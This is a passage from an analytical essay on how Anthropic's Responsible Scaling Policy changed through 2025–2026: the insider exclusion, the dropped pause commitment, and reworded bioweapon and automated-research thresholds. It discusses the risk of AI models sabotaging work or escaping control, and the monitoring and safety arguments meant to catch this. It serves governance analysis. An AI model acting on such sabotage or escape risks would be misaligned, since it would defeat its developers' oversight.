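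The first part of this argument is sound, because the requirement applied to stored models as well as released ones.

The second part is likely but uncertain. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would ideally finish its tests and decide within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It could therefore have had Opus 4 for several weeks before it had to decide. But a decision after May 14 would have left at most eight days to write up the case for the safeguards, get it approved and launch. Calling ASL-3 a precaution also did not exempt Anthropic from the duty, since it had not cleared the model.

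The third part is the weakest. A company may drop a requirement it currently meets because it is costly to keep meeting or hard to prove. Under the old footnote, Anthropic's Safeguards Report would have had to make its case for employees with direct access to the weights, while relying on a preliminary limit on outgoing data. Anthropic might have judged its security to be decent and still found the case hard to make. But the policy required a company that could not make the case to restrict the model, just as if its security were bad.

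Greenblatt listed several ways in which Anthropic could have stayed within its rules. Each would have left some record inside the company:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, perhaps after deleting any copies of the weights outside secure storage | A plan for interim measures from before May 14, which the policy required the company to share with its board and the Trust, and records of any deletions |
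| A late security review found a gap, and Anthropic used temporary measures until it had changed the policy | The date and findings of the review, and a similar plan |
| Anthropic decided that it could not clear Opus 4 only after May 14 | A dated Capability Report, with test results showing that the company had not delayed the decision |

Greenblatt thought the last of these would look especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the standard was lower. Anthropic's permanent controls may also have already met the old standard, and it may have wanted to be free to relax them later. A security assessment against the old footnote would show whether they did. If there was no such assessment and no interim plan, and Anthropic made its decision on Opus 4 before May 14, it would be hard not to share Greenblatt's suspicion.

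The old footnote promised to deal with most insider risk, so the amendment narrowed the commitment, though it is also possible that Anthropic saw it as a clarification. On its update page, Anthropic wrote that the old footnote had "explicitly" excluded only one group, as if others had been out of scope all along. But in the changelog it argued that protection against the newly excluded groups was unwarranted, which it would not have needed to do unless it had been promising that protection.

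Anthropic does not seem to have published the records that would settle the matter. Most plausibly, the old footnote made it harder to release Opus 4 under ASL-3, and Anthropic removed it because it sincerely thought the protection was not worth the burden. It is unknown whether Anthropic also broke its policy for a few days or weeks.

### Do employees of cloud companies count as insiders?

The exclusion came up again in November 2025, in a dispute about people who do not work for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company could not be keeping its promise to resist corporate spies. Anthropic runs Claude in data centers belonging to Amazon and Google, and had just announced that it would use Microsoft's too. With a senior executive's support, a team at one of these companies could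 alter the access logs and get physical access to the machines, which would make it extremely hard to protect the data in their memory.

Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could do. He did not consider it reckless to use these data centers, and he estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within the next year.

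Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere, including the cloud, without exception. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him that the May 14 amendment addressed his concerns. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, also said that the amendment put this scenario out of scope.

This surprised Habryka, who had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees or at most its contractors. He had talked to 5 to 15 people about the policy, and they had expected the exclusion to cover about 50 to 100 people. He estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 on the reading he now understood Anthropic to hold. He also thought this reading had absurd results, since Anthropic could give its weights to the head of a rival company and then call that person an insider. Karnofsky thought his own reading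 was natural, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

Karnofsky was not following the literal wording either. He had taken sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights themselves, but the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which covers a larger group. He asked around and was still not sure why it was worded that way. On his reading, data center staff who can touch the machines but have no permission to use the weights were still in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said that this was not his call and that he did not know all the details.

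Another participant argued that a well-run cloud service prevents its staff from reading customers' data, and pointed to an independent review of Amazon's system that had found no gaps. Habryka answered that such systems do not yet protect data from someone with unlimited physical access to the hardware. Neither persuaded the other, and Habryka still thought Anthropic was probably in breach.

Greenblatt had complained in May that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whom the new footnote covered. Six months later, an Anthropic employee defending the policy could not fully explain the phrase that determined its coverage. A researcher who could log in to a server running Claude but had no permission to access the weights was out of scope under the text but in scope under Karnofsky's reading. Anthropic's own officers settled such ambiguities, so the company could decide how much its amendment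 had changed.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer or revised wording in the next version of the policy. He had also come to think that such specific detail was probably a mistake, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 three months later. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It now only recommends, to the whole industry, that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation applies only once AI can automate research, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plan for that stage includes using AI to search its development logs for concerning behavior by insiders.

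## Why did Anthropic give up its commitment to pause, and was it about to apply?

The insider exclusion lasted nine months. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire policy with version 3.0 and gave up the old policy's central promise not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless the company's protections kept the risk acceptable. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had reached one of the old policy's thresholds.

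### What Anthropic took out and what it put in

Anthropic was not very direct about the removal. Its changelog called version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to the announcement, which does not contain the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct. GovAI quotes him as calling the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version.

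In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), each danger threshold comes with two sets of safeguards. One set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The old thresholds that mattered for future models compare roughly as follows:

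| Threshold in version 2.2 | What version 2.2 required | What Anthropic now plans to do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4: can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals | No such threshold, but regular reports on the risk of sabotage by its models | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
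| CBRN-4: substantially helps a state weapons program | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic expected to require but had not written | Protections as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and proposals to policymakers | Protections that even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to defeat |
| AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, which had to stop theft by states | Research on stronger security, AI-searched records of its own development, alignment tests, public reports | A strong argument that users, insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

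Anthropic loosened what it had promised for later models but, as GovAI stresses, did not lower any safeguard it already had. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry on simpler chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage, but it does not say this about novel weapons or automated research, where the old policy called for ASL-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), inferred that Anthropic presumably does not expect to meet those.

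In return, Anthropic took on two new disclosure duties. One is to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, such as world-class internal testing of its safeguards by January 2027 and broad security improvements by July 2027. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade itself on them, and it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. By April 2, it had met two goals, neither very demanding: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

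The other duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals impose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions in such a structured way. GovAI's view of version 3.0 was negative at first but improved, largely because of the reports and the roadmap.

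### When would Anthropic still delay a model?

Anthropic moved what remains of the pause into an appendix on competitors. It covers three situations, and Mowshowitz pointed out a fourth that is missing:

| Situation | Will Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
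| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Yes, until its own protections are as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | Not covered |

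Mowshowitz thinks the last situation is the most likely, and he presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. Anthropic's stated reasoning supports that presumption, since the company thinks a pause could do harm in this situation.

The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which must meet the old AI R&D-5 test of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Suppose a new model can help a team of experts design a pandemic virus but speeds up AI research by only 30 percent. Anthropic would have to give it protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and warn policymakers, but the appendix would not require a delay. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not provide the protections it still promises unconditionally.

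Both promises depend on facts about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. A delay under the first promise can also end when a rival catches up, even if safety has not improved.

In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That freedom was never in doubt, and the clarification did not require Anthropic to pause. Version 3.4 still included the appendix on competitors.

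### How close was the old commitment to binding?

In February 2026, the commitment closest to binding was the written case required at AI R&D-4, a threshold that Anthropic was finding harder to rule out. On February 10, Anthropic announced its "determination" that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model also counted as having crossed if the company could not show that it was far enough below. Mowshowitz thought that the models were already passing the tests and that Anthropic was relying on general impressions instead. If he was right, the old commitment was very close to applying, and on a strict reading of the policy it may already have applied.

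Meeting the requirement, however, would not have stopped Anthropic from doing much. The company already had the required security, so it would only have had to add a written case that the risk was acceptable. On the same day as its announcement, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of the same material. It had promised such reports when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 because it did not want to rely only on subjective judgments about the threshold. Anthropic did most of this work voluntarily, so it was probably not trying to escape the requirement.

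Fourteen days later, Anthropic deleted the threshold and the requirement with it. The reports continue, but Anthropic no longer has to conclude that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. The change will matter more for later models. Mowshowitz found the argument in the first Risk Report convincing for Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model was not capable enough to carry out serious sabotage without getting caught. As models improve, Anthropic will have to rely more on evidence that they would not attempt sabotage.

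The CBRN-4 threshold was more likely to cause a pause. If Anthropic could not show that Opus 4.6 was far enough below it, the company expected to need the ASL-4 safeguards, which it had still not written nine months after releasing Opus 4. The policy does not explicitly call for a pause in this case, but Anthropic would have had to wait until the standard was written before it could meet it.

There is less public evidence on how close the commitment was to applying. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the first Risk Report, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 outperformed people on many relevant tasks but was not yet capable enough to help seriously with novel weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show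 that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

Anthropic was writing about biological risk in general and did not say that it had failed to clear Opus 4.6 for CBRN-4. But the passage shows how the old commitment could have become binding without anyone discovering a dangerous model. Inconclusive tests counted against the developer, so similarly ambiguous results at CBRN-4 would have been enough to hold up a release.

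AI R&D-5 was further away. In its roadmap, Anthropic thought automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027, about a year after it changed the policy.

These findings concern Opus 4.6 and may not hold for Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that followed it. The old rules covered stored models, so the relevant date is when Anthropic first had a working version of Mythos, not when it announced one. If it had one before February 24, the old wording called for an internal assessment against CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, with a public summary due only once Anthropic deployed the model. But version 2.2 ideally gave the company about a month to test and decide, so a model it first used in February could have passed from the old policy to the new one before any decision was due. Without that date, the public evidence suggests only that Anthropic did not drop the pause in order to release Opus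 4.6, which was already out.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, while its old commitment bound only Anthropic. It says that if it stopped to build better protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping model training would not have helped anyone. He denied that the change was a U-turn, and said that if every competitor were transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better.

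The argument is logically valid, but whether a lone pause makes the world less safe depends on the kind of risk. Suppose that three developers each run a separate 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. If one of them stops, the total falls from about 3 percent to about 2 percent. For the world to end up worse off, losing the first developer's research and example would have to raise the risk from each of the other two above about 1.5 percent. This is possible, but it would require one company to have a lot of influence. A pause by Anthropic would do little to prevent misuse, because a terrorist whom Anthropic turns away can go to a rival with a similar model and weaker filters. The argument is therefore much stronger for bioweapons than for AI systems that escape their developer's control.

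The argument also weakens as Anthropic pulls ahead of its rivals. Kaplan described a scenario in which others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem." But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic listed three ways it speeds up its rivals in its first Risk Report: they can train on its models' answers, learn its methods, and see from its success what is commercially possible. The appendix partly addresses this by retaining a promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead.

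Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to plan for. This suggests that Anthropic was not trying to evade a pause it was about to have to make, but it also means that the company gave up its commitment because of a forecast.

Another argument is that detailed rules become outdated. Anthropic found that fixed capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and in an appendix it called lists of required controls "overly rigid." Karnofsky argued more generally, in Mowshowitz's summary, that developers do not know enough to choose binding commitments wisely and may regret the ones they make. Karnofsky had helped develop the if-then idea in 2023, so his change of emphasis carries some weight, although he was not at Anthropic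 when it made the original promises.

This is a good argument against lists, but Anthropic had already replaced most of its lists with general standards in October 2024, and it never wrote a list for ASL-4. The argument doesn't justify dropping the pause, because a pause can be tied to a flexible standard. Anthropic does this in its own appendix, where it promises that when it is in the lead, it will delay until it can make "a strong argument" that it has contained the risk. Anthropic objected to pausing under such a standard when rivals were close, and it needed the collective-action argument to justify that objection.

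Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone, however much it spent. As an example, it cited RAND's view that SL5, RAND's highest level of security for model weights, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But the next standard Anthropic had promised was ASL-4 security, which GovAI equates with SL4, the level below. The example is still relevant because Anthropic had warned that AI R&D-5 might require security stronger than ASL-4, but it does not show that ASL-4 security was impossible.

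The best argument for the change concerns honesty. When declaring that a model has reached a threshold can halt the business, a developer has a strong reason not to declare it. A Risk Report halts nothing, and Karnofsky counted this in its favor because the writers can afford to be candid. GovAI set out the company's options in similar terms:

- Keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind.
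- Keep the promise and use the existing exception for reckless rivals, which would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.
- Drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else.

GovAI preferred the last of these. Anthropic had also considered defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found a loose definition much harder to notice, so Anthropic deserves some credit for not adopting one.

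### Could Anthropic have foreseen this in 2023?

AI companies were already competing before 2026. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Anthropic should not have made promises that it was "extremely foreseeable" it could not keep. Anthropic more or less agrees with this criticism. In its announcement of version 3.0, it said it had recognized from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help.

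Anthropic presented the safeguards differently to the public at the time. As late as version 2.2, it wrote that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning." It mentioned only in a footnote that it might lower them if a rival behaved recklessly. According to GovAI, this exception covered extreme emergencies in 2023 and was widened in October 2024 to cover any reckless rival. In 2026 the behavior of rivals became the main consideration. Mowshowitz saw this last step as a real change, because the footnote applied only if someone else acted recklessly first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first past a threshold.

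Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Karnofsky wrote that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power, but there was not, and "overreaching" could do harm. A reader replied that political will depends partly on what Anthropic itself says. Its chief executive had often argued publicly against a pause, the reader wrote, and the company could have said loudly that competition was forcing it to give up something important. GovAI argued more mildly that if, by Anthropic's own reasoning, only regulation can solve the problem, the company should push harder for regulation than it has.

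### Who had relied on the promise?

Mowshowitz, in his first post, argued that Anthropic had broken a promise that people had based important decisions on. He thought Anthropic was right to admit this in advance but should still face consequences. He added that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep the old rules just because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who had argued that Anthropic was failing to meet its security promises, thought the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was correct, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable.

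Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so the dispute is about how firm it had let its promise to pause appear. In version 1.0 it committed in bold type to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted this sentence and dismissed the complaint as lazy. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member defended the change by writing that more flexible responses were better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast."

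Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, gave the most useful answer to these complaints. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, had asked when the company decided its commitments depended on a favorable environment. He suggested that it had used them to brush off critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas expected that the company had brushed off some critics this way, though he thought the Hubinger exchange was a poor example. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, because the company had meant its promises to serve as a model for laws. He also said that the impression of ironclad commitments, to which he had contributed, "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism."

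Thomas also said that Anthropic's staff could follow discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that many of them could read drafts close to the final text for at least three months before publication. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only "very recently." The change had been under discussion for 13 months, so it was not a hurried response to Opus 4.6, and it looks less like an escape from a particular trigger. But during those months Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both with the old promise in the introduction, so outsiders were still relying on a promise that people inside the company were thinking of dropping.

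### What stands between a finished model and its release?

Mowshowitz thought the most important flaw in version 3.0 was that it removed the old gate before deployment, and wrote that Anthropic can now "just release things." This is slightly too strong, because the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. But outside the two competitor scenarios, the policy doesn't require the officer to refuse, whatever the assessments find.

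The Risk Reports do not replace the commitment to pause. Anthropic publishes them at regular intervals rather than with each model release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis, but Anthropic decides how reassuring that discussion is. The company requires outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Even then, the reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic does not have to wait for their comments.

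Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead of relying on fixed safeguards, but for now each developer judges its own argument. Mowshowitz would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own, and he doubted that he and Anthropic would stop finding its arguments convincing at the same point. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and writes that third parties should ideally judge the arguments, but no such system exists. Chris Painter of METR, who liked the new reports, was concerned that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually and never prompt an alarm.

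Anthropic also gave up its preparations for a pause. Version 2.2 required it to develop procedures for pausing training, run exercises, and warn people inside the company that a pause might happen. None of this is in version 3.0. Mowshowitz feared that a company that has not practiced stopping will not seriously consider it. Anthropic says the old requirements led it to build the filters that now protect its models against misuse in biology, since it could not have launched without them. Public goals may have some of the same effect, but Anthropic can miss one and still launch, with embarrassment as the only consequence.

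GovAI was less worried about losing the pause, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to use it. It still considered the change a loss, because stopping would have required a sacrifice and so would have been a believable signal of danger. A report in which the company admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. GovAI also feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without copying its reports. It suggested that Anthropic could at least require its board to approve any model above a set capability level, or guarantee a minimum of staff and money for the goals in its roadmap. Neither would be much of a burden, and Anthropic could do either without waiting for its competitors.

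## How were danger thresholds reworded before the model releases of 2026?

After February 2026, Anthropic could release most models even if they had reached a danger threshold, but it still had to judge whether they had reached one and explain its view. By July 8 it had amended its policy four more times. Three of these amendments redefined a threshold, each within weeks of the release of a new model.

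| Version | Effective date (2026) | Main change | Models that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | New definition of automated AI research | Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, in April |
| 3.2 | April 29 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | None before version 3.3 |
| 3.3 | May 26 | New definition of help with novel weapons | Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 |
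| 3.4 | July 8 | Another new definition of automated AI research | Claude Opus 5 on July 24 |

### From helping experts to replacing one

CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), as in version 3.0, a model met this threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's example of such actors was a moderately resourced team backed by experts.

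To meet the threshold in version 3.3, a model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team using the model must be able to design and deploy a chemical or biological agent from start to finish, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests in footnotes that the "small number" might be hundreds, and that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

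So Anthropic raised the bar in two ways, by requiring substitution instead of help and by requiring it from start to finish. It lowered the bar in one way, by accepting a less destructive weapon. Some models would therefore meet one text and not the other:

| What a hypothetical model can do | Reaches CB-2 in version 3.1? | In version 3.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time an expert team needs to develop a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, though the team still needs its leading specialist | Yes | No |
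| Replace the specialist who designs such a pathogen, but not the one who works out how to spread it | Yes | No |
| Replace every such specialist, but only for a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19 | No | Yes |
| Replace every such specialist for a pathogen far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | Yes |

Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the next model in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and therefore a weakening of the policy. The third row is an exception, but he was right about the changes most likely to matter. He also doubted Anthropic's account of the danger, because a shortage of top virologists is one barrier among many and he presumed that a well-funded state program would have a chance with second-tier ones. He did not think it obvious that a model must help with every stage. He understood why someone might prefer the new definition, but thought it set the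 threshold too high.

The phrase "significantly help" in the old definition was too vague. Anthropic already believes that its models can save experts in these fields substantial time. If that counted as significant help, models would reach CB-2 long before they enabled anyone to build a weapon they could not have built otherwise. Anthropic could have fixed this by stating how much help counts, such as doubling a team's chance of success, without requiring the model to replace anyone.

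### Revision or clarification?

Anthropic described the change in two ways. On its policy page, it wrote that the change "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern." Two days later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 called version 3.3 a minor update and the new threshold a "clarification of the intent" behind the old one. The system card printed the old and new texts side by side, which is how Mowshowitz learned of the change. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique on LessWrong, agreed with him that it was a revision that raised the threshold.

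To support its description, Anthropic said that its past arguments for why a model had not reached the old threshold would also show that the model had not reached the new one. This is probably true, but it would also be true if the new threshold were harder to reach, because a model that falls short of a lower threshold also falls short of a higher one. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would also have had to argue that a model below the new threshold would have been below the old one.

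The way Anthropic was already judging models offers a better defense of the new wording. In April, under the old text, it cleared Mythos Preview because of the model's limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Those limits are good evidence that a model cannot replace a leading scientist, but weaker evidence that it cannot help a team of experts, who can supply the judgment themselves. Anthropic seems to have had something like the new test in mind before it wrote it down. That makes "clarification of the intent" more believable, but it also suggests that Anthropic had not been applying the old text as written.

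The system card for Opus 4.8 shows the same mismatch. Anthropic thought the model gave limited help to people who could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise. That uncertainty was central under the old definition, with its expert-backed team, but matters much less under the new one.

Anthropic also skipped its more expensive tests on Opus 4.8 because it judged the model to be weaker than Mythos Preview. It ran automated tests, but no sessions in which experts probe the model and no trials with human participants. In one automated test, built with the company Dyno Therapeutics, the model had to learn from a small dataset how RNA sequences relate to an unexplained measurement, then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score higher. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th-percentile human score at prediction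 but fell short of the 75th percentile at design.

*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* expressed some doubt that Anthropic should have skipped new evaluations just after rewriting the threshold. Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on two of the tests, the RNA predictions and a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past DNA suppliers' screening. On the DNA test, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic said its grading script had wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. That may well be correct, but it makes the test weak evidence of which model was more dangerous. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview on most of the other tests, so it is not the model for which the new wording mattered most.

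### Did Claude Mythos 5 reach the old threshold?

Twelve days after Opus 4.8, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend important software and released Fable 5, which has more filters, to the public.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It found the model too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert, though it thought replacing such experts "may now be possible in a few areas." It also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel bioweapons and "materially increase their chances of success."

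The last finding closely matches the old definition, since an expert team whose chances have materially increased has had significant help. The old definition also required that the weapons could be far worse than COVID-19, so Mythos 5 would have stayed below the old threshold too if it could help only with less destructive ones. But Anthropic did not argue this in its summary and relied instead on the model's failure to replace experts. On the plain meaning of the old text, Mythos 5 probably reached CB-2.

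The company may have known this when it changed the text. It used Mythos 5 extensively before releasing it, and it usually tests several versions of a model during training. The amendment came 14 days before the release, so the company probably had some evidence about the model's abilities in biology by May 26, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model meets CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, so it treats Mythos 5 as if it does. It was also unsure about CB-2, but there it treated the model as if it did not qualify. The cases are not equal, since the evidence for CB-1 is stronger. But version 2.2 counted such doubt against the model, so Mythos 5 would have been hard to clear under that version.

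### Anthropic applied most of the protections anyway

If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 was at CB-2, its policy would have called for extending its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and sending recommendations to policymakers.

Anthropic largely extended the protections without declaring the threshold crossed. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that detect requests for frontier biology research, and in Anthropic's apps the latest Claude Opus model answers those requests instead. Vetted users with beneficial projects can access Mythos 5's biology abilities through a separate program. Anthropic admitted that it had favored wide coverage over precision to launch sooner, which presumably blocked some harmless research and lost it some goodwill. A company that had changed the definition only to avoid work would not have done this. The recommendations to policymakers are harder to check,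 because Anthropic could share them privately.

Anthropic's protections were still weaker than those it recommends to the industry at CB-2, where even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to reach a model's dangerous abilities. It thought a determined, highly sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected biology abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this, and it judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low, though higher than for any earlier model.

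The rewording therefore affected the published verdict more than the safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether the company is meeting the matching standard for the industry. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 was at CB-2, it would have had to report both a crossed threshold and an unmet standard. Anthropic disclosed the security weakness anyway, but a reader who looked only at the verdict would have been reassured.

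The change in February mattered more. If Anthropic had been unable to clear Mythos 5 under version 2.2, it would probably have needed ASL-4 safeguards before releasing it. By June, no finding about biology could have delayed a release on its own.

### Who checks whether a model can replace a specialist?

Anthropic based later judgments on this one. In July, it cleared Claude Opus 5 for CB-2 after running only automated tests. Opus 5 did about as well on them as Mythos 5 and occasionally slightly better. On a multiple-choice virology test, for example, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. Even if that is right, Anthropic was comparing Opus 5 with a model that had itself been difficult to clear.

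Outside reviewers later examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, an updated model, and agreed that it was unlikely to have reached CB-2. But they criticized Anthropic's evaluation for relying heavily on time-consuming, subjective assessments by possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that an independent organization had tested the abilities CB-2 covers or verified Anthropic's claims about them. METR had tested the model for other risks, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own.

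The new definition makes this gap more serious. Many biologists could say whether a model had helped them, but far fewer can judge whether it could replace one of the world's few hundred best specialists. Most of the evidence needed to judge that is too dangerous to publish.

### Three definitions of automated research in five months

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research and development. In version 3.0 of its policy, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

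Version 3.1 replaced this with two conditions, either of which meets the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, in a way that means the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration."

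In version 3.4, Anthropic kept the first route unchanged and made the second stricter. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI help over at least three generations of models. It must also seem likely, not just possible, that continuing the trend would bring further acceleration.

Anthropic said on its website that it made the April change because readers had found the original wording unclear. That wording could have meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which differ because twice as much research effort may produce less than twice as much progress. The company also said there that the update did not significantly change the substance. It was slightly more forthcoming in the policy's changelog, which mentioned "some substantive changes" to the definition.

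### How AI could double the pace without reaching the threshold

AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which multiplies its effective compute by nine. Two years of this give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer whose progress is twice as fast gains 81-fold in a single year.

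Suppose 9x a year is the fastest pace Anthropic has ever seen without AI help, but ordinary progress is getting harder. This year's gain would have been only 3x without AI tools, and is 9x again with them. AI has doubled the pace, because a 9x gain equals two successive 3x gains, but a chart of overall progress would look the same as before.

Version 3.1 compares progress only with the 3x expected without AI, so this case meets its test for doubling. AI is assumed to be responsible, and it would be hard to deny that the trend *could* lead to further acceleration, so Anthropic would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed. It would not have to under version 3.4, because progress would also have to be twice as fast as the old 9x, which means 81x. Since 81 is 3 to the fourth power, AI would have to make progress four times as fast as it would have been without AI.

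The table gives the yearly gain needed under each version, assuming that both the 2018–2024 pace and the fastest pace without AI were 9x:

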